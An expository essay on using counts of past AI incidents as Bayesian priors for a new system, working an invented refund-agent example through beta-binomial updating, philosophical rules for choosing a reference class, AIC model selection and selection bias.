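# Past AI incidents as a source of prior probabilities for new failures, and the problem of choosing the reference class

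## How a count of past incidents becomes a probability for a new system

A new AI system has no record of its own, so a maker, insurer or regulator estimating how likely it is to cause harm can start from how often earlier systems did. They must first decide which earlier systems to count. To estimate the probability that a particular aircraft will crash, for example, someone could count crashes among all aircraft, among aircraft of the same make, or among those one airline has flown in the last ten years, and would get a different frequency each time. Philosophers of probability call the problem of choosing which group to use the reference class problem.

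*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists estimating risks for insurance policies among the uses of incident reports. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, propose starting the probability of harm from the usual rate in the system's domain, which would differ between medical imaging and algorithmic trading, and refining it as the system's own incidents come in. The starting probability depends heavily on which domain is chosen. An AI agent that pays refunds belongs to both customer service and payments, which may have very different incident histories.

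### What gets counted

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. Organisations that count incidents had not agreed on a definition as of July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*. The *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets the rules for a public archive of reported AI harms, includes both alleged harm and near harm. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) reserves "incident" for actual harm and puts near misses under "hazards". The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* uses the same two categories.

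The choice of definition changes the count. Suppose an AI agent sends a refund a hundred times too large and a bank employee stops the payment. That is an incident under the database's rules and a hazard under the OECD's. If the agent's own spending limit had stopped the payment, Atherton and McGregor would usually record no near harm, because a built-in safeguard had worked as designed. Both sets of rules treat financial loss as harm. Perset and Aranda call an incident of this kind "serious" only if it causes serious harm to property, and they let each jurisdiction decide how much harm that is. Counting news articles instead of incidents also inflates the total, because several articles often describe one event.

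A count of incidents means little without a denominator, called the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for harm, such as miles driven, uses or deployments. The AI Incident Database cites air travel, where fatalities per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970.

Srivastava and Sah's case study shows how wrong an estimate can be without a denominator. Their formula for expected loss multiplies the probability that a system fails, the probability that a failure turns into harm at a given level of automation, and the average size of the harm. They apply it to Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software release. They treat the actual loss as if it were the expected loss, put the probability of harm after failure at 0.9 and the maximum exposure at $500 million, and solve for a failure probability of about 0.98 per deployment.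 That figure comes from a single release, which is famous because it failed, so it is not a frequency. Estimating how often such releases fail would require knowing how many trading firms updated their software without trouble.

The base rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure. For deployments, this is the share of cases in which an incident occurred. The cases in the denominator make up the reference class. A new system's candidate classes are the reference classes that would be reasonable for it.

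### The refund agent

The following example is invented, along with all its numbers. A company is about to release an AI agent that handles customers' complaints and can pay them refunds. One release of a system into real use, say at one client's shop, counts as one deployment. The company wants the probability that a deployment will bring a serious incident, meaning a failure that costs the client or its customers a large sum. It has records of three groups of earlier deployments, and no deployment appears in more than one group:

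- Class A: earlier customer-service chatbots with no power to pay. 4 of 400 deployments had a serious incident.
- Class B: other companies' agents that could move money. 6 of 60 did.
- Class C: the company's own earlier releases. 0 of 12 did.

The raw base rates are 1%, 10% and 0%. There is a case for using each class. The chatbots did much the same job as the new system and left by far the longest record. The money-moving agents could do the same kind of damage, and Srivastava and Sah's formula suggests that their rate might be higher because an agent's mistake can take effect at once, whereas a chatbot's usually has to pass through a person before any money leaves. The company's own releases came from the same engineers and went through the same testing.

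### From a count to a prior

Twelve clean deployments do not make an incident impossible, so the 0% should not be taken literally. Bayesian statistics handles this by using a distribution over all possible incident rates instead of a single figure. The prior is the distribution a person holds before considering the new system's own record, and the posterior is the distribution afterwards.

The beta distribution, written Beta(α, β), is the convenient choice for a rate between 0 and 1. Its density at the unknown incident rate π is proportional to π^(α−1) × (1−π)^(β−1). Its mean, α/(α+β), is also the probability of an incident in the next deployment. α behaves like a running count of deployments with an incident, and β like a running count of deployments without one.

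The update takes one line of algebra. If the rate is π, the probability of seeing y incidents in n deployments is proportional to π^y × (1−π)^(n−y). Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by this quantity, the exponents add, and the result is another beta distribution:

Beta(α, β) becomes Beta(α + y, β + n − y).

A textbook chapter, *Chapter 3 The Beta-Binomial Bayesian Model*, uses an election campaign as an example. The campaign manager turns thirty old polls into a Beta(45, 55) prior for the candidate's support, with a mean of 45%. In a new poll, 30 of 50 voters support the candidate. The posterior is Beta(75, 75), which raises the expected support to 50%.

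For the refund agent, the procedure runs twice, first with the class's record and then with the agent's own. It starts from Beta(0.5, 0.5), a common choice in engineering risk analysis that represents knowing almost nothing. This distribution has a mean of 50%, but it carries only as much weight as a single deployment, so real data soon outweigh it. Adding the record of the money-moving agents, 6 deployments with an incident and 54 without, gives the prior for the new agent, Beta(6.5, 54.5), with a mean of 6.5/61, or 10.7%. If the agent then completes 30 deployments without an incident, adding 30 to the second parameter gives Beta(6.5, 84.5), and the mean falls to 7.1%.

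| Reference class | Record | Prior for the new agent | Prior mean | Mean after 30 clean deployments | Mean after 1,000 clean deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: chatbots that cannot pay | 4 of 400 | Beta(4.5, 396.5) | 1.1% | 1.0% | 0.32% |
| B: others' agents that move money | 6 of 60 | Beta(6.5, 54.5) | 10.7% | 7.1% | 0.61% |
| C: the company's own releases | 0 of 12 | Beta(0.5, 12.5) | 3.8% | 1.2% | 0.05% |
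| All of them pooled | 10 of 472 | Beta(10.5, 462.5) | 2.2% | 2.1% | 0.71% |

Because 400 of the 472 pooled deployments are chatbots, the pooled figure mostly reflects the chatbots' history and is not a neutral estimate.

The means also don't show how firm each prior is. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about half a percentage point for the chatbots. For the company's own releases it is about 5 points, which is more than the mean itself. With so few releases, the choice of starting distribution also matters. If the company had started from Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally plausible, the prior mean for its own releases would have been 7.1% instead of 3.8%, while the mean for the chatbots would have risen only from 1.1% to 1.2%.

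The algebra is valid only if the deployments are independent and each has the same probability of an incident. Voters in a poll roughly meet these conditions, but AI deployments may not, because many can run on the same model, and one flaw in it could cause incidents in all of them at about the same time. Applying a class's record to the new agent also requires assuming that the agent is exchangeable with the members of the class, meaning that relabelling the cases would not change one's probabilities.

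### What the new agent's own record changes

Before the agent's first deployment, the estimated probability of an incident depends almost entirely on the choice of reference class. The highest prior mean is 9.5 percentage points above the lowest. After 30 deployments without an incident, the gap between the highest and lowest estimates is about 6 points, and after 1,000 it is just over half a point.

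The larger the class behind a prior, the more slowly new data changes the estimate. *Lecture 20 Bayesian statistics II* explains that the posterior mean lies between the prior mean and the frequency in the new data. The prior's share of the weight is (α+β)/(α+β+n), where n is the number of new deployments. After 30 deployments, the chatbots' record still has 93% of the weight, the money-moving agents' record has 67%, and the company's own earlier record has only 30%. The estimate from the company's own releases therefore drops by more than two thirds over those 30 deployments, while the estimate from the chatbots barely moves. The chatbots give the lowest estimate at first, but the company's own releases do from the 36th clean deployment onwards, so someone looking for a reassuring class would choose differently depending on when they looked.

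Although the gap between the estimates narrows, the ratio between them stays large while the new agent's record is clean. After 1,000 clean deployments, the estimate based on the money-moving agents is still about twelve times the one based on the company's own releases. For an agent that will go into a great many shops, that is a large difference in the expected number of serious incidents. The ratio shrinks once the new agent has incidents. With 20 incidents in 1,000 deployments, the estimate would be 1.7% based on the chatbots, 2.5% based on the money-moving agents and 2.0% based on the company's own releases, and the choice of class would affect few decisions.

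### What zero incidents prove

The company may feel that its own record of 0 in 12 ought to settle the matter. A short calculation shows how little that record rules out. If the true rate is π, the probability of n deployments in a row without an incident is (1−π)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for π gives the highest rate that the clean record leaves standing at the usual 95% level of confidence:

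upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 12 the bound is about 22%. Carter and Woolson derived this formula for small trials of new treatments in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (2004), and they warn against concluding that a treatment is harmless because a few patients came to no harm. The money-moving agents' rate of 10% is well below the bound. A company whose true rate was 10% would still have a 28% chance of twelve clean deployments in a row, so the record cannot show that this company is safer than the firms in class B. The company would need 299 deployments without an incident to bring the bound below 1%.

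Medical researchers often use the rule of three, a shortcut that puts the upper bound at 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples larger than 30. For twelve deployments it gives 25%, which is somewhat too high, so the exact formula is better.

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate rather than an estimate of it. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, notes that regulators have companies use the rule to assign frequencies to some side effects that never appeared in trials, and that the result can overstate how common those effects are. The Beta(0.5, 12.5) prior for the company's own releases is less pessimistic than the bound, with 95% of its probability below about 14.5%. This is because the starting Beta(0.5, 0.5) favours rates near 0 and 1, and a record with no incidents makes rates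 near 1 very unlikely.

These figures also depend on whether anyone was looking for incidents. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells reviewers who find a report of zero events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed, and for how long. If the company learned of problems only when a client complained, some of its twelve deployments may have had incidents it never heard about, which no formula corrects for.

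### The question

Bayesians are used to analysts starting from different priors. In *Chapter 4 Balance and Sequentiality in Bayesian Analyses*, from the same textbook as the election example, three analysts with different expectations study the same sample of films and reach three different posteriors. Those differences plainly come from the analysts' opinions, whereas each prior for the refund agent comes from a count of actual deployments, which makes it easier to overlook that somebody had to choose among the priors.

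Suppose the company's policy is to release a product only if the probability of a serious incident is below 5%. The estimates based on chatbots, the company's own releases and the pooled record all meet that limit. The estimate based on money-moving agents does not, and the policy would prevent the roughly 70 clean deployments needed to bring it below 5%. Managers who have seen the whole table and want to release the product choose the chatbots, sensibly arguing that the new agent does the same job. A critic who has seen the same table and wants to stop the release chooses the money-moving agents for an equally sensible reason. Choosing a class after seeing the estimates can bias the result, though the reasons for the choice may still be good. Can anyone defend a prior chosen this way?

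## Philosophical arguments about which class is the right one

If the refund agent had one correct reference class, it would not matter when the managers picked theirs, because anyone could check their choice against it. Since the nineteenth century, philosophers have looked for a rule that identifies the correct class. Several of their rules eliminate some candidates, but none identifies a single class for the refund agent.

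Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, traces the problem to the English logician John Venn, who wrote about it in 1866. Venn pointed out that every thing has indefinitely many properties and so belongs to indefinitely many classes. Nothing about the thing itself determines which class is right for a given purpose. In his example, John Smith is thirty, lives in India and has cancer. Suppose that 98 in 100 men of thirty live another year, as do 90 in 100 residents of India and 20 in 100 men with cancer. All three statements can be true, but each gives him a different chance of surviving the year.

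The refund agent is a customer-service system, an agent that moves money and a product of its company. The records cover only a sample of each of these classes: chatbots that cannot make payments, other companies' money-moving agents, and the company's own earlier releases. The refund agent belongs to none of these samples. Suppose also that the recorded money-moving agents did other work, such as settling invoices, and that none of the company's earlier releases could make payments. Then no recorded deployment combines customer service with the power to pay, which is the combination the company wants to know about.

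### Narrow classes and reliable ones

The best-known rule comes from the German philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who recommended the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Thorn, in *Two Problems of Direct Inference*, splits it into two principles. First, knowing the frequency in a class gives a person a reason to adopt it as the probability for any member. Second, that reason no longer holds if the person knows of a different frequency in a subclass that also contains that member. For example, someone who knows how often dogs in general have fleas, and how often dachshunds do, should use the dachshund figure for a dachshund.

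Each added detail makes the reference class more like the case but leaves fewer members to count, which makes the frequency less reliable. The narrowest class contains only the case itself, so its frequency is either 0 or 1, and nobody knows which until the outcome is known. Venn sensibly advised widening the class as long as the gain in numbers outweighs the loss in similarity, but two people can weigh the gain and the loss differently.

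For the refund agent, Reichenbach's rule excludes the pooled record, because narrower classes have different frequencies. It probably also excludes the company's own twelve releases as too few to be reliable. That leaves the chatbots and the money-moving agents, neither of which contains the other. Reichenbach advised making no judgment in such cases, but an insurer who must quote a premium cannot follow that advice.

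Henry Kyburg, an American philosopher, replaced single frequencies with intervals. Under his rule, a narrower class overrides a broader one only if the broader class's interval does not fit inside the narrower one's. In Thorn's example, the question is whether a southern Californian has a degree. If 25% of Californians have one, and we know only that between 10% and 40% of southern Californians do, the rule sets the probability at 25%. The rule also prevents a class with one member from overriding a broader class, because the single-member class has an interval from 0 to 1 and every other interval fits inside it.

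Kyburg's rule can be applied to the refund agent using 95% confidence intervals:

| Record | Base rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All deployments pooled | 2.1% | 1.0% to 3.9% |
| Chatbots | 1% | 0.3% to 2.5% |
| Money-moving agents | 10% | 3.8% to 20.5% |
| The company's own releases | 0% | 0% to 26.5% |

(The last interval is wider than the 22% bound given earlier because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% at the upper end.)

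The pooled interval fits inside the interval for the company's own releases, so the company cannot use its clean record to set the pooled record aside. The records for chatbots and money-moving agents each override the pooled record, but they conflict with each other, and neither class is narrower than the other. Thorn considers a case in which two overlapping classes have frequencies of 40% and 60%, and finds it reasonable to conclude only that the probability lies in the range from 40% to 60%. The same reasoning would put the refund agent's probability between 1% and 10%, or between 0.3% and 20.5% if we account for the intervals. Both ranges include the company's 5% limit, so the company still doesn't know whether to release the agent.

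Even the range may be too narrow. Devanesan notes that two drugs taken together may add to each other's effect, cancel out or do harm, so it may not be possible to predict their combined effect from what each does alone. Similarly, an agent that handles complaints deals with people who want money, and if it can also make payments, it can give them some. The combination could be more dangerous than either feature alone.

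Kyburg also noticed that preferring narrow classes encourages artificial ones. Thorn gives the example of predicting whether a neighbour's dachshund, Flint, will live to twelve. Someone could put Flint in a class with all dachshunds that died before twelve. The class is narrow and its statistics are excellent, but they are no evidence of how long Flint will live. A manager could likewise group the refund agent with the 54 money-moving deployments that had no incident. Most theories exclude such classes by requiring "projectable" properties, which are suited to generalising from known cases to unknown ones. Thorn complains that these theories don't explain what makes a property projectable, and proposes criteria for which statistics are relevant.

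Excluding artificial classes does little to settle real disputes. Cheng (2009), in *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, observes that parties to a lawsuit expect a sceptical jury, so they propose plausible classes that favour them rather than absurd ones. The managers and the critic do the same here.

### Classes that no further split would change

Wesley Salmon proposed using the broadest class that is homogeneous, meaning that no relevant way of dividing it further would change the frequency. The pooled record fails this test because it contains groups with rates of 1% and 10%. The money-moving agents are harder to judge because 60 deployments are too few to show whether the class is homogeneous. Suppose that half of those deployments had a spending cap, and that one of the six incidents occurred with a cap and five without. The rates would be 3% and 17%, but a split at least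 that uneven would occur about one time in five even if caps made no difference.

More data would help test any one way of splitting a class, but Salmon's condition for a correct class covers every possible split. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale*, point out that nobody can find a class that meets this condition, or even verify that a given class does, with finite data and computation. Forecasters therefore can't use the condition to tell whether they have chosen the right class.

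Franklin (2010) offers a more practical version in *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*. An analyst finds the features that are correlated with the outcome, either by measurement or from prior knowledge, and uses the class of cases that share all of them. For example, the number of bathrooms is relevant to a house's price if houses with more bathrooms sell for different prices on average. For the refund agent, the relevant features surely include handling complaints and being able to make payments, and the class of cases with both features is empty.

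Franklin illustrates this situation with an old example about a Texan philosopher. Suppose that 99% of Texans are millionaires, that 1% of philosophers are, and that nobody has counted Texan philosophers. He calls the problem of combining the two figures "unsolved". If the figures were close, the choice between them would hardly matter. When they conflict, he considers any combination unreliable and resorts to arguing about which feature matters more. The refund agent's two figures differ by a factor of ten.

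### Whether another account of probability avoids the problem

All these rules start from frequencies. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that the other main accounts of probability face the reference class problem too, each in its own form, and that the problem therefore does not come from equating probability with frequency.

On the classical account, probability is the number of favourable possibilities divided by the total number of equally possible ones, so it depends on how someone lists the possibilities. If the list is "incident" and "no incident", the probability that the refund agent causes an incident is one half. If the list is "mistaken payment", "fraud" and "no incident", it is two thirds. On the logical account, probability measures how strongly a body of evidence supports a hypothesis. The probability given that the agent handles complaints differs from the probability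 given that it moves money. Even when all the evidence is combined, someone must still choose a measure of support and a language in which to express the evidence.

On the propensity account, probability is the tendency of a repeatable set-up to produce an outcome. Each AI deployment is an instance of many kinds of set-up, and their tendencies can differ. On the subjective account, probabilities are a person's degrees of belief (credences). If those beliefs ought to follow known frequencies, the person has to decide which frequencies to follow.

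Some versions of these accounts avoid the reference class problem. One version of the propensity account assigns a tendency to this single deployment in its particular circumstances, so there is no need to choose a kind of set-up. Radical subjectivism requires only that a person's beliefs obey the rules of probability. Hájek calls accounts like these "no-theory" theories because they leave it unclear why probability should guide anyone's actions. Devanesan notes that radical subjectivism allows a person to be 99% sure that the sun will explode tomorrow, provided that they are 1% sure it will not. Similarly, learning only that the refund agent has some tendency of its own does not help an insurer set a premium.

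Devanesan was replying to the philosopher Jonathan Fuller, who had proposed treating the risk to an individual patient as a credence, or degree of belief. The doctor would still have to decide which of the patient's many reference classes should shape that credence.

Hájek separates two questions. The first is the metaphysical question of what the probability of an incident really is. He answers that probability is fundamentally conditional, so there need not be a single correct figure. The probability of an incident can be 1% given that a system does customer service and 10% given that it moves money, without contradiction. The second question is which of these conditional probabilities a person should act on, and Hájek concedes that this question remains. The managers and the critic can therefore both quote true figures and still disagree about which one the release decision should be based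 on.

### What exchangeability requires

Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who developed the radical subjectivist view of probability, gave Bayesians a way to decide which cases to treat alike instead of looking for the correct class. Deployments are exchangeable for a forecaster if the probability they give to any pattern of incidents depends only on the number of incidents, not on which deployments had them. If an old deployment and a new one are exchangeable, the forecaster must give the same probability to an incident in only the old one as to an incident in only the new one.

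De Finetti proved that this judgment has a strong consequence. If a person regards an unlimited series of yes-or-no cases as exchangeable, their probability for any particular sequence of n cases with y incidents must have the form

P(sequence) = ∫ π^y × (1−π)^(n−y) × p(π) dπ,

where p is a probability distribution over π. The person must therefore reason as if every deployment had the same unknown incident rate π, with p as the prior for it. When p is a beta distribution, this gives the updating rule used for the refund agent.

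Judging a new agent exchangeable with older deployments requires a strong assumption when the technology changes. Before seeing any outcomes, the forecaster must be willing to swap the new agent's label with that of any old deployment without changing any probability. The new agent may run on a newer model, use more tools, serve different customers and be monitored more closely, and the forecaster must believe that none of this shifts the probabilities. Someone who thinks that newer models make fewer mistakes, or that clients will trust them with larger sums, cannot believe this.

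Deployments can have the same probability of an incident and still not be exchangeable. Those that share a model can fail together, so two incidents on one model may be more probable than two on different models. A weaker judgment is that deployments of the same kind are exchangeable with each other but not with those of other kinds. Partial pooling starts from this judgment and estimates each class's rate partly from the others.

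A forecaster who rejects exchangeability can still use the old record, but needs an extra assumption about what has changed. Suppose the company starts from the money-moving agents and argues that its newer model halves the risk. The estimate falls from 10.7% to 5.3%, which is still above the 5% limit. The six incidents in 60 deployments provide no evidence for the halving, so the company would have to find it elsewhere. It might also be tempted to assume a slightly larger reduction to bring the estimate under the limit.

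A record of past incidents can sometimes make exchangeability hard to defend. If the 60 money-moving deployments are exchangeable, every set of six is equally likely to be the set with incidents, and the chance that all six are among the 30 earliest is only 1.2%. That pattern would be good reason to think the rate had changed over time. But a steady rate among old systems does not show that a new kind of system will share it. Exchangeability makes the forecaster's assumption explicit, but a critic and a manager can disagree about it without either being incoherent.

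### Letting the data choose

Cheng, a law professor, proposed handing the choice to statistics. He treats a reference class as a statistical model. A class that is too narrow resembles a curve that bends to pass through every point in a graph: it follows random noise and predicts new cases badly. A class that is too broad resembles a straight line through points that plainly curve. Statisticians already have formulas for balancing the two errors. A common one is the Akaike information criterion, or AIC:

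AIC = 2k − 2 ln(L),

where k is the number of quantities the model must estimate from the data and L is the probability of the data under the model's best-fitting version. A lower score is better.

For the refund agent, the competing models are different ways of grouping the 472 earlier deployments, with one incident rate for each group:

| Grouping | Rates to estimate | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| Everything together | 1 | 98.9 |
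| Chatbots apart from the rest | 2 | 90.1 |
| All three classes apart | 3 | 89.8 |
| Money-moving agents apart from the rest | 2 | 88.0 |

The single pooled rate does much worse than the other groupings, and the grouping that separates the money-moving agents from everything else scores best. The difference between 1% and 10% is therefore probably not noise, but this does not settle where the new agent belongs. It belongs with the money-moving agents if they had more incidents because they could pay, but it may belong with the chatbots if they had more because settling invoices is error-prone work. Every recorded agent that could pay also settled invoices, so no formula applied to these records can separate the two explanations.

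Cheng limits his proposal to courts. He writes that nobody knows how to find the best model of a phenomenon, but a court only has to decide which party's reference class is better, and it can compare them using a formula like AIC. Franklin agrees that the approach is workable, but he thinks the statistical literature offers equally credible alternatives. A company that sets its own prior has no opposing party to propose a rival class.

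The method can also mislead when an analyst chooses a model after seeing the data. Fatollahi and Alishahi (2022), in *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection*, argue that AIC and similar criteria are reliable only when there is a reason, independent of the current data, to consider each model. Suppose an analyst looks at the refund agent's table and then proposes a model in which the rate is exactly 10% for money-moving agents and exactly 4 in 412 for everything else. The model has nothing left to estimate, so its penalty disappears and its score improves from 88.0 to 84.0, although its fit to the records is unchanged. The penalty doesn't count the estimating that the analyst did by hand. If an established theory had predicted those two rates in advance, the score would be justified. Adding many models without a good reason for each causes a similar problem, because one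 of them is likely to fit well by luck.

### Many predictions and single releases

Roth and Tolbert show that the problem shrinks when someone makes many predictions. Two models that predict whether patients will return to hospital might both match the overall frequencies in every class anyone has checked, yet often give different probabilities for the same patient. Roth and Tolbert's procedure collects the patients for whom the probabilities differ by more than a chosen margin and divides them into two groups according to which model gives the higher probability. At least one group must be fairly large. Its actual frequency of return cannot match both models' average predictions, so at least one model's average must be wrong by more than half the margin.

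The analyst then corrects that model's predictions for the group, which reduces its squared error, and looks for the next group on which the models disagree. Each such group serves as the reference class in which the analyst finds a mistake. The error cannot fall below zero, so the process must end, leaving two models that agree closely on almost every patient, even if neither was right at the start.

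The method needs a lot of data. In Roth and Tolbert's example, getting the models to within 5 percentage points of each other on 95% of cases takes about 34,000 cases, ignoring constant factors. With the refund agent's 472 records, and models that start out about as accurate as the pooled rate, the same formula guarantees agreement only to within about 13 points, which is wider than the 9-point gap between the managers and the critic.

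Roth and Tolbert do not claim to solve the problem of the single case, and a decision to release a new AI system is usually close to a single case. A company makes few such decisions, and their procedure needs cases drawn from the same source as those it will predict, which is hard to assume when each release changes the technology. The procedure could be used for smaller, more frequent events. For example, if a payments firm scores millions of refunds for signs of error, any group of refunds on which two models disagree will soon have a measurable error rate. But the firm would learn about individual refunds, when it wants to know about serious incidents across a whole deployment.

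The new agent's record could eventually help the company choose between the classes. Thirty deployments without an incident would be about eleven times as likely under the chatbots' prior as under the money-moving agents' prior. But the company would get that evidence only by releasing the agent, and it needed the prior to decide whether to release it. Waiting for such a record is not an option for an AI catastrophe, which some people argue has no reference class.

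## When choosing the class afterwards biases the prior, and when it does not

None of the philosophers' rules picks out a single class for the refund agent, so someone has to choose one, and that person usually already knows a good deal. A manager may have seen every class's frequency before choosing the chatbots. A critic may choose the money-moving agents only after the new agent has failed at its first client. Either may have wanted a particular answer from the start.

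A forecaster who sees the frequencies before choosing a class goes wrong if they then ignore the classes they did not pick. A forecaster who already knows the new agent's outcome goes wrong if they use it both to choose the class and to update the prior. A forecaster who wants a particular answer mostly misleads the audience, who see the chosen class but not the search that led to it.

### How far chance alone can move the estimate

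Suppose the company sorts 1,000 earlier deployments of customer-service agents by the client's industry: airlines, hotels, retailers, phone companies and banks, with 200 deployments each. Suppose also, though nobody knows it, that the industry makes no difference and the true rate of serious incidents is 2% everywhere. Each class will have four incidents on average, but the actual counts will scatter. By the Poisson approximation, a standard formula for counts of rare events, the probability that a class has k incidents or fewer is

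F(k) = Σ e^(−4) × 4^j / j!, summed over j from 0 to k.

The mean of a count equals the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that the count exceeds k. The lowest of five counts exceeds k only if all five do. The highest exceeds k unless all five are k or lower. So:

expected lowest count = Σ [1 − F(k)]^5 = 0.912 + 0.619 + 0.257 + 0.058 + … ≈ 1.85

expected highest count = Σ [1 − F(k)^5] ≈ 6.4

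The industry that looks safest will typically have an observed rate of 0.9%, and the one that looks most dangerous 3.2%. A manager who quotes the first and a critic who quotes the second will differ by a factor of about 3.5, even though all the industries have the same underlying rate.

The gap grows with the number of classes to choose from. With twenty classes of 200 deployments each, the lowest rate averages 0.4% and the highest 4.1%. Larger classes shrink the gap. With five classes of 2,000 deployments each, the lowest and highest rates average about 1.6% and 2.4%. A low incident count is also weaker evidence when someone chose the class because of it. A class of 200 deployments named in advance would have at most one incident about 9% of the time, but at least one of five such classes would have a count that low about 38% of the time.

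Judging by the AIC scores, chance explains much less of the original dispute about the refund agent, so the managers and the critic are mostly arguing about which class is relevant. Choosing the class afterwards can involve both problems, and a forecaster who has dealt with the noise still has to argue about relevance.

### Why the order of events need not matter

Bayesians have a good defence of choosing the reference class late. A prior should include everything a person knows apart from the new data, and Bayes' rule does not depend on when the person thought of it. If a forecaster remembers on Friday that airlines have used similar agents for years, leaving out that experience because it did not come to mind on Monday would waste evidence.

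The defence also covers classes that someone picked because of their frequencies. The statistician Philip Dawid set out the argument in a 1994 paper on selection paradoxes. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) quotes him as saying that Bayesian posteriors are "already fully conditioned on the data". The forecaster picked the airlines because of the counts, which are already in the calculation, so the choice adds no information.

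This is an application of the likelihood principle, under which the data affect the posterior only through the likelihood, the probability of what happened at each possible incident rate π. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) describes the principle as following naturally from Bayesian reasoning. Suppose one analyst planned to watch 200 deployments and saw four incidents. Another planned to stop at the fourth incident, which came in the 200th deployment. Both likelihoods are proportional to π^4 × (1−π)^196, so both analysts should reach the same posterior from the same prior. Their p-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if some hypothesis were true, can differ because a p-value also depends on results the analyst might have seen but did not.

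Suppose the five industries' counts come out as 2 for airlines, 3 for hotels, 4 for retailers, 5 for phone companies and 6 for banks. A forecaster who believes that all five industries and the new agent share one rate multiplies the likelihoods together:

π^2(1−π)^198 × π^3(1−π)^197 × … × π^6(1−π)^194 = π^20(1−π)^980.

Updating Beta(0.5, 0.5) on all five records gives Beta(20.5, 980.5), with a mean of 2.05%. The manager can name airlines as the reference class and the critic can name banks, but both get 2.05% if they keep all five records in the calculation. If each drops the other four industries, the manager gets 1.2% and the critic 3.2%. The defence therefore works for a late choice of class only when that choice doesn't remove evidence from the calculation.

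Senn shows that selection can also be harmless when the classes really differ. In his simulation, ten drugs have true effects drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and an experiment measures each with a noise variance of 4. He picked one drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the best result in another 500. In theory, the best estimate of the true effect is one fifth of the measured effect in both cases. The simulated fractions were 0.19 for the drugs picked at random and 0.20 for those with the best result. The drugs with the best result had higher measurements, but a given measurement supported the same estimate of the true effect however the drug was picked.

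This is because the prior already corrects for luck. Someone who knows how true effects vary across all drugs has, in effect, already compared the winner with all other drugs, so the other nine in the experiment add no information about it. The same would hold for industries. Suppose the forecaster knows that industries' rates follow a Beta(4, 196) distribution, with a mean of 2% and a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point. The estimate is then 1.5% for airlines and 2.5% for banks, whether the forecaster looked at one industry or all five.

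Five years later, in *Dawid's Selection Paradox* (2013), Senn added a case in which a Bayesian must correct for selection. Suppose an experimenter takes 200 measurements of a single drug, splits them at random into ten samples of 20, and reports the sample with the highest average. The correction is needed because the other nine samples are evidence about the same quantity. The same applies to the five industries, because they share one rate and the company has in effect split a single record of 1,000 deployments into five.

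### Misjudging how much the classes vary

Both calculations depend on a belief about how much the classes differ. Calculating 2.05% means assuming that they do not differ at all, and using the Beta(4, 196) prior means assuming that the forecaster knows the whole distribution of rates across industries. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, points out that a prior can be vague about one effect and still be "infinitely informative" about the distribution that effects come from. When he drew true values from a normal distribution, a sample of 100 gave a poor picture of its shape and a sample of 1,000 only a fair one. A company with records from five industries has far less information than that.

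Someone who knows little may choose a flat prior, which treats every value as equally plausible. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (Yekutieli, 2008) tests this choice on 100,000 simulated quantities, most of them close to zero. Each was measured once with noise, and a statistical test picked out the 932 most striking results. With the correct prior, 95% intervals contained the true value for 95.3% of the selected quantities. With a flat prior, they contained it for 95.1% of all 100,000 quantities but for only 65.4% of the selected ones. A flat prior implies that very large effects are common, so it does not pull estimates that are extreme by chance back towards the rest.

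Dawid and Yekutieli agree that such results mislead, but they propose different remedies. Dawid blames the prior. In a comment posted under Senn's 2013 article, he said that choosing a quantity after seeing the data, especially by looking for the best result, can leave the answer's sensitivity to the prior "enormously inflated". Yekutieli changes the updating rule for some cases:

adjusted posterior ∝ prior × likelihood ÷ probability of selection at that rate.

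He argues that Dawid's reasoning holds only when each new set of data comes with a new quantity. If someone keeps drawing data about the same quantity until a result passes some test, the posterior needs the adjustment. In an extreme case, suppose a company keeps assembling groups of deployments until one has exactly two incidents, and shows only that group. The record carries no information about the rate, because the company would have shown the same record whatever the rate was.

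*Bayesian Selective Inference* (Rasines and Young, 2020) illustrates the distinction with a university that sees exam grades only for the students it admitted. The university can estimate one admitted student's ability without a correction, provided its prior describes the whole population of students. But it needs a correction to estimate the population's average ability, because the missing grades were low. Rasines and Young recommend correcting as a general precaution, since an analyst often cannot tell which situation applies.

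For the refund agent, the better remedy depends on which records the forecaster can see. If the forecaster has all five, it makes more sense to improve the prior by estimating from them how much the industries vary, as hierarchical models do, than to adjust for selection. Senn's formula for related drugs illustrates the effect. In his example, the best drug scores 3 and the others average 1. If the drugs' effects are independent draws from a known distribution, the estimate for the best drug is 2, however many drugs the experiment included. If all the drugs have the same unknown effect, the estimate is 1.27 with five drugs and keeps falling towards 1 as the number of drugs grows. The formula uses the drug's own score and the others' average, and the estimate is the same whether or not anyone picked the drug for being the best. The forecaster needs to adjust for selection when they see only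 one record and somebody else has the rest.

### Counting the new agent's outcome twice

Choosing a class after the new agent has started work can lead to a different mistake, counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the agent completes 30 deployments without an incident, and the company adds them to its 12 earlier releases, which also had none, to make a class of 0 incidents in 42. If the company uses this class as the prior and then updates on the same 30 deployments, it estimates the probability of an incident at 0.7%. Counting each deployment once gives 1.2%.

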